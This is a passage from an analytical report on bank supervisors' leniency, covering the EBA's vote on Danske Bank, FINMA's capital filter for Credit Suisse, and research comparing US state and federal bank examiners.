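The draft alleged four breaches between 2007 and 2014. According to Agence Europe's *Inaction of European Banking Authority in Danske Bank case under fire*, one concerned the two supervisors' failure to cooperate, one concerned Estonia's supervision, and two concerned Denmark's. The Danish FSA's argument about the division of responsibilities did not fully answer the charges, because some of them rested on general banking law, which required the home supervisor to oversee the management of the whole group.

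The board met in Paris on 16 April 2019. The EBA's minutes, *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), record that the Danish and Estonian members spoke first and argued that the facts did not support the conclusions and that the legal analysis was strained. Some other members thought the draft judged old conduct by current standards, or relied too heavily on the Russian letters. Many thought the two authorities had cooperated well. Some panel members complained that they had had little involvement in assessing the accused authorities' comments. One member supported the proposal, arguing that its purpose was to improve supervision, not to punish anyone.

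The main legal objection was that the duties were not "clear and unconditional", as the EBA put it ten days later in its letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019). On this view, a directive that tells authorities to supervise banks and cooperate with each other, without saying how, is too vague for anyone to say that the authorities broke it. The letter added that a number of members had acknowledged, with hindsight, failings in both countries' supervision.

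The EBA kept the voting record secret until October 2021. The record showed that only France had voted in favour. Denmark and Estonia voted against, along with Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Sweden, according to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021). The other 14 authorities abstained or were absent. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021) counts 12 abstentions, including Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom.

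### What the Commission and Parliament said

The result caused an outcry after newspapers obtained the draft. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for financial services, regretted that the EBA had not acted and said its new powers against money laundering would work only if it changed how it made decisions. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, said the case was "not closed for us".

Pervenche Berès, who had led the European Parliament's work on reforming the EBA, accused the national supervisors of wanting to bury the scandal and protect each other. Sven Giegold, a Green member of the Parliament, called it "grotesque" that the two accused authorities had been allowed to vote. Both asked the Commission to bring its own infringement proceedings against Denmark and Estonia. The Commission already had proceedings open against the two countries, but those concerned their incomplete adoption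 of the Fourth Directive.

In a statement that May, the Danish FSA (2019) said the board had decided that the Danish regulator did not breach EU law. The minutes record only that the board did not approve the recommendation. The Danish FSA was right, however, that the two accused authorities' votes had not decided the outcome, since without them the count would still have been eleven to one against the recommendation.

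### A weak case or mutual protection

The legal objections were serious, and a court might well have rejected the draft too. The Danish government's adviser had to piece together who was responsible for the branch, which supports the complaint that the duties were unclear. Estonia had carried out inspections, and the two supervisors had written to each other repeatedly. It is also unclear how much checking the law required of a home supervisor when the host kept reporting that the controls were adequate.

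But the members who rejected it had an interest in reading those duties narrowly. According to the minutes, several remarked that other supervisors could also face criticism when their banks failed or broke the rules. This is a fair point about hindsight, but it is also a reason for any supervisor to avoid setting a precedent. All six EU countries in the Nordic and Baltic region voted against, and the Danish FSA describes that region as very exposed to money laundering because of its cash flows with Russia. Those authorities had the most to fear from a strict standard, though they may also have known the case best.

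The panel's behaviour is harder to explain. Six of its seven members came from national authorities, but only one authority voted for the draft when it reached the board, so at least five of the six did not support their own panel's proposal. They may have changed their minds during the debate or had doubts from the start. The European Court of Auditors also found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*.

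The national supervisors on the same board had been willing to condemn a national authority at least once. In July 2018, the board adopted a finding of breach against Malta's financial intelligence unit over money laundering at Pilatus Bank. That unit, however, had no seat on the board. ESMA's similar board adopted the critical report on BaFin, but the report did not accuse BaFin of breaking the law.

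Some EBA members had suggested that a peer review of that kind, or a report on lessons learned, would be a better way to deal with Danske's supervisors. If the legal form was their only objection, they could have asked for either that day. Instead the EBA closed the investigation, promised general work on improving supervision and left the draft unpublished, although its staff had advised publishing it.

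The most likely explanation is that the legal case was debatable, which gave the members a respectable reason to vote in the way that also suited them. The vote doesn't show which reason mattered more, and that is a serious weakness in itself. When regulators judge a fellow regulator, an acquittal is poor evidence of good supervision, even if it is correct.

### New rules and a new authority

The European Ombudsman concluded in 2022 that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. The EBA replied that its rules had not allowed it to exclude them, and that the Commission had advised during the agency's creation that no member should ever be denied a vote. The EBA had also resisted publishing the record, arguing that publicity would increase pressure on members to follow national interests, but the Ombudsman thought secrecy made such pressure more likely.

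Since January 2020, members with a conflict of interest have had to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. The change was part of a wider reform that the European Parliament approved on 16 April 2019, the day of the Danske vote (European Union, 2019). Berès had wanted an executive board with independent members, but the member states insisted on keeping national supervisors in charge. The new rule would have removed two votes from the Danske decision without changing the result, because it does not exclude members who expect to be in the same position one day.

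Estonia, the host country, and the United States imposed the toughest sanctions. In February 2019 Finantsinspektsioon banned Danske from operating in Estonia, and the bank left that October. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It admitted misleading American banks about its Estonian customers and controls to keep its access to the dollar system. The American case did not depend on whether either supervisor had done its job.

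The EU has since given the work of preventing money laundering to a separate agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt. AMLA started work in mid-2025 and took over the EBA's responsibilities in this field at the beginning of 2026. In 2027 it is due to choose about 40 high-risk financial groups that operate across borders, which it will supervise directly from 2028. A chair and five full-time members, who do not represent national authorities, will make decisions about those groups. National supervisors will remain responsible for the thousands of other firms.

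## Switzerland: FINMA and Credit Suisse

In March 2023 Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, was close to running out of cash, and the Swiss government arranged an emergency takeover by the other, UBS. Credit Suisse's home supervisor was the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). FINMA inspected the bank almost twice a month for five years and told it what to fix, whereas Denmark's supervisor had mostly asked Danske Bank whether its controls were sound and forwarded the answers. Credit Suisse still changed little. From 2019 FINMA also let the parent bank report about CHF 15 billion more capital than ordinary accounting rules would have allowed.

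The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) is the fullest account of what the authorities did. The committee held 79 hearings and read internal records of the authorities and the bank. The economist Birchler (2024), one of the committee's experts, worked out the effects of the capital relief in *Auswirkungen des regulatorischen Filters auf die Credit Suisse*.

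### Many demands, little change

Nine months after the takeover, FINMA (2023) published a count of its own actions.

| FINMA's action | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 2018–2022 | 108 |
| Points the bank had to fix | 2018–2022 | 382 |
| Points with high or critical risk | 2018–2022 | 113 |
| Preliminary investigations | From 2012 | 43 |
| Reprimands | From 2012 | 9 |
| Criminal complaints | From 2012 | 16 |
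| Completed enforcement proceedings against the bank | From 2012 | 11 |
| Completed enforcement proceedings against individuals | From 2012 | 3 |

FINMA had spotted many of the right problems. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, it doubted that Credit Suisse's strategy could last, objected to its pay policy, warned about the frequent changes of top managers and found gaps in its controls against money laundering. But FINMA made its demands in annual letters, sometimes repeating the same request for years, and very rarely issued a formal ruling. From 2015 at the latest, it regularly told the bank to report major regulatory developments without being asked, but the bank did not. When FINMA asked for plausible estimates of how the bank's situation would develop, the answers lacked "sufficient quality", according to a legal commentary by cdbf.ch.

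The enforcement proceedings had a different weakness. Each dealt with a particular breach, and FINMA got most of what it asked for, but the bank then broke the rules elsewhere. The committee found it incomprehensible that nobody could establish which individuals were responsible for so many breaches.

Managers also had little financial reason to change. Between 2012 and 2022, Credit Suisse paid more than CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages. Over the same period, it made a cumulative loss of CHF 32.3 billion and paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses.

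### The regulatory filter

The capital relief concerned Credit Suisse AG, the parent bank that owned the group's subsidiaries in Switzerland and abroad. Swiss accounting law requires a parent company to value its subsidiaries at their purchase price or current value, whichever is lower. Until 2019 the bank applied this test to all its subsidiaries together, so gains on some could offset losses on others. A change in the law then required it to value each one separately.

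Suppose a bank bought two subsidiaries for 50 each, and one is now worth 70 and the other 40. If the bank values them together, it records them at their combined cost of 100, since they are worth 110. If it values them separately, it records the first at its cost of 50 and the second at 40, for a total of 90. Switching to separate valuation therefore lowers the bank's reported capital by 10, although neither subsidiary has changed.

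In 2017 FINMA ruled that Credit Suisse could add this difference back when calculating its regulatory capital, an adjustment FINMA called a regulatory filter. The bank could use the filter only to the extent that unrecorded gains on its good subsidiaries covered the losses on the bad ones, so the relief shrank as losses mounted. In the example, the first subsidiary's unrecorded gain of 20 covers the filter of 10. If that subsidiary's value fell from 70 to 55, the gain would shrink to 5 and so would the filter.

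FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it was worth CHF 15.3 billion when Credit Suisse first used it at the end of 2019. Birchler gives the following figures for the parent bank's core capital, which absorbs losses first. The ratio is that capital divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets.

| | September 2019, before the change | End of 2019, without the filter | End of 2019, with the filter |
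|---|---|---|---|
| Core capital (CHF billion) | 48.3 | 36.3 | 51.6 |
| Capital ratio | 12.4% | 10.4% | 13.5% |

The minimum was 10%, so without the filter the bank would have passed by less than half a percentage point. The filter counted as a risky asset, so removing it lowers both the capital and the risk-weighted assets in the ratio. For most of the next three years, the filter stayed near CHF 15 billion as losses accumulated and the rest of the capital shrank. By the third quarter of 2022, it made up more than half of total capital. Without it, the ratio would have been 5%, half the minimum.

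Whether this was forbearance depends on what the new requirements are compared with. Birchler points out that the filter kept the bank's requirements where they had been before the change, but relaxed them relative to the law that now applied. FINMA prefers the comparison with the earlier requirements. It argues that separate valuation destroyed no value, and that the filter came in a package that also abolished older, less transparent forms of relief and gradually raised the capital required against the filter until 2028. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) had reservations at the time and thought FINMA was missing a chance to tighten the requirements.

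The second comparison seems better. FINMA chose not to apply a stricter rule to a bank that would barely have met it. The favour amounted to three percentage points of capital at first and about five later. Forbearance is rarely this easy to measure, though national supervisors in the euro area once had similar discretion over what counted as capital.

The committee considered the filter lawful but inappropriate, because FINMA's ruling had interpreted its legal basis very broadly. It also found that the filter had obscured the parent bank's condition and let it avoid raising capital when that might have been easier. Credit Suisse disclosed the amount every quarter, but in a form outsiders could hardly understand. Birchler could not say whether the bank would have raised capital earlier without the filter, or whether that would have saved it.

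### The auditors' warnings

The filter depended on the subsidiaries' current values, which Credit Suisse estimated itself. FINMA hired the audit firm BDO to check the estimates. In June 2020 BDO reported that Credit Suisse had overvalued the subsidiaries BDO examined by USD 12 billion, plus or minus 3 billion. It noted that the bank valued four of them at USD 64.8 billion, nearly twice the stock market value of the entire group.

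FINMA accepted the criticism but applied the smallest correction in BDO's range, reasoning that this was the first such check. The largest correction would have eliminated the filter. Even with the smallest, Credit Suisse's filter was far above the permitted amount, which Birchler puts at CHF 6.1 billion in one passage and CHF 9.1 billion in another. The bank cut the filter to CHF 12.9 billion for two quarters, but it was back at CHF 15.3 billion by mid-2021.

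In its second report, in November 2021, BDO estimated the overvaluation at USD 14 billion. Write-downs of that size would have left the parent bank's ratio between 5% and 7%. FINMA again resolved some doubtful points in the bank's favour, but this time it pressed for large write-downs, which Credit Suisse included in its end-2021 accounts, about a year and a half after the first report. FINMA noted that the bank had used up capital between 2019 and 2021 by buying back its own shares.

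In autumn 2022, with the ratio close to the minimum, FINMA let Credit Suisse reassign CHF 7.9 billion of the filter from foreign to Swiss subsidiaries, which carried lower risk weights. This increased the ratio by only 0.19 percentage points. In return, FINMA made the bank raise CHF 4 billion from investors.

### Missing powers and unused ones

FINMA maintains that its record shows it "exhausted its options and legal powers", RTÉ reported. It cannot fine banks, and it wants the power to do so, to publish details of its enforcement proceedings, and to intervene earlier. It also wants a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for particular tasks. In its 2024 annual report, FINMA welcomed the committee's support for these requests.

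Some of these gaps were real. Germany's BaFin could at least fine Wirecard for late accounts. A regime for senior managers would address the committee's complaint that nobody could be held responsible. The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK* also reported that the committee considered FINMA rather understaffed by international standards. But fines would probably have achieved little by themselves, because Credit Suisse had already paid billions to other authorities and claimants without reforming.

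The defence is much weaker on capital. FINMA could have refused the filter, capped it or given it an end date without new powers, and it has since acknowledged the criticism that the filter had no limit in time or amount. It could also have enforced BDO's first valuation and put more of its demands into formal rulings, as it did with the filter. The capital increase of November 2022 shows that FINMA could make Credit Suisse act when it had something to bargain with.

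FINMA told the committee that the bank had accepted the wider 2017 package only on condition that it got the filter, and that the government's agreement depended on this too. The committee found no evidence for either claim. Committee member Roger Nordmann nevertheless said FINMA had been "pressured" into granting the filter. If FINMA's account is right, Credit Suisse had close to a veto over its own capital requirements.

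Birchler suggests two further reasons for FINMA's leniency that FINMA itself has not given. The SNB could not have lent to an officially undercapitalised bank without emergency legislation, and announcing that Credit Suisse was short of capital might have deterred the investors who would have had to supply more. The ultimate threat, withdrawing the licence, was hardly credible for a bank of this size, especially as FINMA did not consider the bank's preparations for an orderly wind-down adequate until the end of 2022.

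This fits the authorities' behaviour in the bank's final months. From September 2022 FINMA met its senior managers every week. Customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion in October after a journalist tweeted that a big bank was in trouble. FINMA drafted a restructuring plan and rehearsed parts of it with American and British authorities. The finance minister and the SNB's chairman both publicly endorsed the bank's new strategy in December, although the authorities' joint steering committee had concluded by the end of November that a turnaround was unlikely.

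Fear of a panic is a less convincing explanation for 2020 and 2021. The bank was not yet losing deposits on that scale, and stopping the share buybacks would probably have alarmed investors less than a forced sale of new shares. Legal caution and hope that the bank would recover seem to have mattered more in those years.

There is little sign that FINMA favoured Credit Suisse because it was Swiss. Its leniency favoured one Swiss bank over another, since UBS had already switched to valuing its subsidiaries separately and needed no filter. Birchler objects that relaxing a rule for the weaker bank is unfair to a competitor that has borne the burden of complying. Switzerland had no foreign-owned bank of similar size for comparison.

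### The government's part

There is clearer evidence that the government protected the large banks than that FINMA did. After the state rescued UBS in 2008, Switzerland adopted strict rules for "too big to fail" banks, whose collapse would do so much damage that the state would have to rescue them. Until about 2015, these rules were among the most advanced in the world. Then, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, resistance to stricter regulation grew among politicians and officials, who wanted to keep the large Swiss banks competitive. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, made concessions to those banks over the objections of FINMA and the Swiss National Bank.

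The most damaging delay was in creating a public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee that lets a central bank lend far more to a failing bank. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommended such backstops in 2016, and other major financial centres soon introduced them. FINMA and the SNB wanted one by 2018 at the latest. The Federal Council settled the main features only in spring 2022 and had to create the backstop by emergency decree in March 2023.

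FINMA also came under growing political pressure. Its chair fell out with the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, and resigned at the end of 2020, halfway through a second term. The committee does not connect this pressure with the leniency towards Credit Suisse, but the pressure is unlikely to have encouraged FINMA to confront a large bank.

The authorities shared information poorly. The full Federal Council first heard about the bank's critical condition in August 2022, and only briefly. Because he feared leaks, Maurer had a special meeting in November cancelled and briefed colleagues without written documents. He and the SNB's chairman also held what they called "non-meetings" with Credit Suisse's chairman. FINMA attended only three of these and did not learn about all the others. When Maurer handed the ministry to Karin Keller-Sutter at the end of the year, he described the bank as stable,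 though it had run into further difficulties over Christmas. The agency that oversees auditors made its first special inspection of the Credit Suisse audits in the summer of 2023, after the takeover.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) still placed the main blame on the bank's directors and executives, for years of mismanagement. In its press release, the committee added that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis, and it credited them with preventing a global one. This finding is compatible with serious criticism of the authorities, because a supervisor can fail to prevent a collapse without causing it.

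The rescue made up to CHF 257 billion of public money available, of which the bank used CHF 168 billion. UBS gave up the state guarantees in August 2023, and the federal budget suffered no loss.

### Lawsuits over the rescue

As part of the rescue, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds. These bonds count towards a bank's capital because their owners can lose everything in a crisis. The owners sued, and in October 2025 a Swiss court cancelled the order. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, reported that the decision might cost UBS billions or might cost it nothing. The case was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

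The authorities have done better in related cases. In July 2026 a New York appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland (Frank 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). Switzerland's highest court upheld the use of emergency powers, according to the lawyers Feller and Frey (2026) in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*. In October the same court reversed a lower court and found that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's top managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). These cases raised different legal questions from the bond dispute, so they are a poor guide to its outcome.

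### Stricter rules for UBS

UBS is now Switzerland's only global bank, so the state has even more reason to want it to succeed. The state also has more reason to fear that it will fail, because no other Swiss bank is big enough to take it over.

The main dispute, like the filter, concerns the parent bank's holdings in its subsidiaries. A Swiss parent bank needs core capital equal to only about 45% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries. If a subsidiary loses a dollar of value, the parent loses a dollar of core capital but has set aside only 45 cents against that loss. The other 55 cents come out of the capital that protects the parent's own business. In April 2026 the government proposed raising the requirement to 100% over seven years. According to Mondaq's *Too big to fail reforms*, this would in practice affect only UBS.

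UBS calculates that fully backing its foreign subsidiaries with capital would require another USD 22 billion, on top of some USD 15 billion it already holds because of the takeover. It regards this as insurance against the extremely unlikely event that they all become worthless at once. *Banking regulation*, by the business federation economiesuisse, adds that the EU, Britain and the United States have no such rule.

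These arguments had some success at first. A committee of the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, wanted to let UBS use AT1 bonds for part of the requirement, according to Swissinfo's *UBS scores interim win on capital buffer rules* (2026). But on 23 September the full house voted 29 to 16 for 90% core capital, as trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reported. UBS puts the cost of that version at about USD 16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). Its options range from retaining more capital to shrinking abroad, wrote Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*

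On 24 November the economic committee of the National Council, the lower house, also backed 90%, by a narrow majority according to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026). The bankers' association attacked the decision the same day and appealed to the full chamber, according to *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026).

FINMA's new powers are part of a broader argument about reform. In August 2026 the business federation economiesuisse opposed a general tightening of the rules in *Die Finanzstabilität mit verhältnismässiger Regulierung stärken* (2026), arguing that one large bank's crisis did not justify stricter rules for the whole financial sector. Meanwhile, FINMA has kept up its inspections, carrying out 113 in 2025, mostly at large banks, according to its report for that year. Credit Suisse's history suggests that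 the number of inspections matters less than what FINMA does when a bank ignores the results.

So far, the Swiss parliament has been strict with UBS despite its status as a national champion. The upper house resisted heavy lobbying and chose a stricter rule than those of competing financial centres. This fits the theory that a home country is tougher when it expects to pay for a failure itself, and the Swiss had just seen how much public money a rescue could require. But they were also strict after rescuing UBS in 2008, and their resolve weakened within about seven years. The government now proposes to take that long to phase in the new rule.

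## United States: state and federal examiners rating the same banks

State and federal supervisors have both examined thousands of small American banks, a year or so apart, and rated them on the same scale. Their ratings show how a local supervisor and a more distant one judge the same bank under the same rules, a comparison that none of the earlier cases offers. If supervisors close to a bank are more lenient, the state ratings should be better than the federal ones.

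### How the rotation works

An American bank can get its licence, called a charter, from the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer.

Examiners give a bank a CAMELS rating at the end of a full examination. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of the six, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A 1 or 2 means few concerns, and regulators class banks with a 4 or 5 as problem banks. The ratings are confidential, but they affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

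State banks once faced a state and a federal examination in the same year. After Congress passed the Riegle Act of 1994 to reduce this burden, the two supervisors began alternating examinations every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this schedule to avoid a problem with most comparisons of supervisors. Banks can choose their supervisor by changing their charter, so a supervisor's ratings may reflect the kind of bank it attracts. For example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the federal agency for savings banks in 2007, after other federal agencies had begun to question its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. Under the rotation, the date determines which supervisor examines a bank, regardless of the bank's condition.

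### Two ratings of the same bank

The study covers 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Most were very small. In 1996, the average bank that alternated between state and FDIC examiners had assets of $95 million. The banks were also fairly healthy, because a bank rated 3 or worse leaves the rotation.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

rating = level for that bank + level for that quarter + β × F + error

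F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes changes over time that affected all banks, such as a recession. β is then the average gap between federal and state ratings of the same bank.

The gap was 0.095 points, with a standard error of 0.011, roughly as if federal examiners rated one bank in ten a full point worse than state examiners did and gave the other nine the same rating. The gap was widest for management (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

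| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 476 | 179 | 73% |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 3,189 | 2,102 | 60% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 | 69% |
| All upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 | 45% |

According to the paper's abstract, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. In these counts, the ratio is 1.6 overall and 2.2 for downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners also gave more of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 at its first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed.

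The state examiners were lenient, but they still made well over a third of the downgrades, including 844 that put a bank in the rating range where serious concerns begin.

Banks reported slightly more capital, more bad loans and lower profits after federal examinations than after state ones. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. Lending grew at the same rate under state and federal examiners.

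### Leniency and bank failures

The gap between federal and state ratings varied a lot from state to state. Where the share of banks that failed was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 40% wider. The FDIC also had to sell failed banks' assets at deeper discounts in the more lenient states. A bank that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners was more likely to become a problem bank later, by 40% for each standard deviation of that difference.

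This is weaker evidence than the gap itself. A problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so the last result partly uses ratings to predict ratings. Failures are a better test, but a local recession could explain both the failures and the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners became more lenient when unemployment rose, and they acknowledge that a causal interpretation would need further assumptions.

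A second test of whether the rotation made supervision laxer compared the banks' ratings before and after it began. Federal examiners took part in every examination of these banks before the rotation, and in alternate examinations afterwards. Over the next two years, the banks' ratings improved by 0.08 compared with those of similar federally chartered banks whose regime didn't change. This comparison doesn't depend on who examined a bank in a given year, so it is useful support for the main finding.

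### Local economies, training and capture

Agarwal and colleagues considered three reasons for state leniency: concern for the local economy, a lack of resources, and capture by the banks.

Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap widened by around 50%. A similar fall in house price growth widened it by around 20%. If a state supervisor closes a bank in a recession, the state may lose jobs and loans when it most needs them. Federal agencies have less reason to care which state loses those jobs.

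States were also closer to the federal standard when they spent more of their budget on training or had more examiners with over five years' experience. Inexperienced examiners may not see what is wrong with a bank. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget made no detectable difference.

The researchers tested for capture using measures such as convictions of public officials for corruption and a ranking of states' integrity laws. Neither was related to leniency. States with higher public spending per head were clearly more lenient, but spending is a very indirect sign of corruption, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

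They also tested the revolving door, the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. States whose examiners often moved into finance were less lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if the revolving door explained the gap. The authors concluded that banks were hiring good examiners, but they used the same measure of job moves to test both examiner quality and the revolving door. The two effects could partly cancel out, so the result is evidence against the revolving door as the main cause but doesn't rule it out.

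In the 2012 working paper version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues interpreted the causes differently. Banks pay examination fees to the state but not to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and larger banks pay more. Because state examiners were especially lenient with larger banks, they saw suggestive evidence of capture. By 2013 they still reported that the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about 30% with each standard deviation of bank size, but they had changed their interpretation. A large bank pays more fees, but it also employs more people and is harder to examine, so the finding about size is consistent with all three explanations.

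### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) sent the authors a seven-page rebuttal of the working paper in March 2012. In *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Rehm interviewed two other critics, California banking commissioner Bill Haraf and Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

One objection was that the examinations are not really separate, because state and federal examiners often work together and discuss ratings, especially before a downgrade. George said the difference came down to whose letterhead was on the report. But if both agencies shaped every rating, ratings should depend little on which agency issued the report, and the measured gap was large. Cooperation would normally shrink that gap, and could exaggerate it only if the agencies let the federal side lead when they expected a downgrade.

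Haraf pointed out that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. But as Amit Seru, one of the paper's authors, replied, there is no reason why, for fifteen years, banks should keep getting worse just before the federal examiners' turn.

The state supervisors had a better case about upgrades. CSBS noted that, in the working paper's figures, the FDIC was more likely than the states to upgrade banks as well as to downgrade them. The working paper also said that states did not systematically overturn federal decisions. In the 2013 version, by contrast, states gave 54% of the upgrades to banks they shared with the FDIC. The federal share of downgrades fell between versions, from 76% to 73% for the Federal Reserve and from 65% to 60% for the FDIC, but stayed well above half. The finding that states partly reverse federal downgrades is therefore less secure than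 the finding that federal examiners downgrade banks more often than state examiners do.

Haraf also objected that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve System. Seru answered that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper, and that someone inside had to run the analysis because the ratings were confidential. That confidentiality also prevents outsiders from rerunning the analysis.

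The most serious objection was that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. CSBS argued that state examiners understand local conditions and that good supervision often fixes a problem without a downgrade. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute summary of recent research, lends some support to the first point, reporting that examinations produce more information when examiners are closer to the bank. The rotation shows that the two supervisors disagree, but judging whether strictness helps requires evidence about what happens to the banks.

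### Drawing the strict examiner in 2008

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the rotation to find such evidence. It studied state banks that had alternated regularly between state and federal examiners before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. If the state had led a bank's last examination, a federal agency was due to lead one in the next 18 months, and vice versa. Some banks therefore met the stricter examiner early in the crisis only because of the schedule.

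The researchers predicted who would examine each bank from whose turn it was on the schedule. This addresses the possibility that federal agencies stepped in where they expected trouble. The two groups of banks also started out alike, with an average rating of about 1.58 and capital of about 11% of assets at the end of 2007, according to conference slides by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), also titled *Supervising Failing Banks*.

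| Outcome, mid-2008 to end of 2013 | Effect of a federal examination early in the crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 0.22 worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 5.7 percentage points higher | 18% |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, failed banks only | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund as a share of assets, failed banks only | 9.2 percentage points lower | 22% |
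| Growth in lending | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

The gap in ratings was more than twice the average in the earlier study, probably because banks differed more in health during the crisis. The early examination had lasting effects because overstretched supervisors focused on banks they had already identified as troubled.

Supervisors decide when most American banks fail, so a strict supervisor closes more banks in a crisis. Lenient supervision may still lead to more failures in the long run by letting weak banks take risks for years. This could explain the seemingly inconsistent finding by Agarwal and colleagues that lenient states had more failures, although that link could also just reflect weak local economies.

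Closing banks earlier seems to have saved the insurance fund money. The estimate of this saving is the weakest in the table, since it rests on 116 failed banks and is only marginally significant. Stricter examiners probably also closed some healthier banks, which are cheaper to close. Correia and colleagues attribute at most about a third of the saving to speed.

Stricter supervision reduced lending. Some of the lost loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay, but lending to businesses also fell, although those loans had defaulted less often than property loans. By 2018 the researchers could no longer detect a difference. They decline to say whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient overall, so CSBS's objection still has some force. Some banks that a federal examiner would have closed stayed open under a state examiner, and nobody has shown how many of them should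 have stayed open.

The study also shows how lenient supervision can go unnoticed. In the five years before failure, the average failing bank's ratio of capital to assets fell by about 9 percentage points. About 4 of those points appeared only when the bank corrected accounts it had already filed. Banks made such corrections most often just after an examination, and more often after a federal examination than a state one. The toughest enforcement orders depend on a bank's reported capital, so when a lenient examiner leaves overstated capital uncorrected, action seems unnecessary. BaFin and the Danish supervisor had a similar problem when they relied on what Wirecard and Danske told them.

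### Examiners' careers

The revolving door between regulators and industry is still the most popular explanation for lenient regulators. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), who had all worked on the rotation study, tested the idea more broadly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They collected CVs from a professional networking website for more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators, about 10% of whom moved between regulation and industry each year, according to the economist Cochrane (2014).

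Lucca and colleagues compared states and found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, most departures would be expected when enforcement was light. The researchers think a "regulatory schooling" explanation fits better. Regulators learn how the rules work, and banks pay more for that knowledge when enforcement is vigorous. This gives regulators a reason to be strict, or at least to favour complicated rules.

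Lucca and colleagues also found that the private sector hired more regulators during economic booms, which suggests that ordinary demand for staff explains many of the moves. Agencies have found it harder to keep people. Of those who started in regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The best educated tended to leave soonest. A lifetime ban might therefore reduce capture but make the supervisor less capable, and the rotation study found that less experienced examiners were more lenient.

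These are patterns across many people, so they could easily fail to reveal an examiner who softened one rating for a future employer. The people who chose to post their CVs may also be more interested in changing jobs than their colleagues are. Later work has not filled this gap. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) offers a theoretical model of how revolving doors can distort the signals regulators give about risky firms. One of its examples is Greg Becker, who joined the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 2019 while running Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that supervision had become less assertive after a change in the law. The example shows a close relationship, but it doesn't show that the relationship affected any decision about the bank.

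### From state banks to national champions

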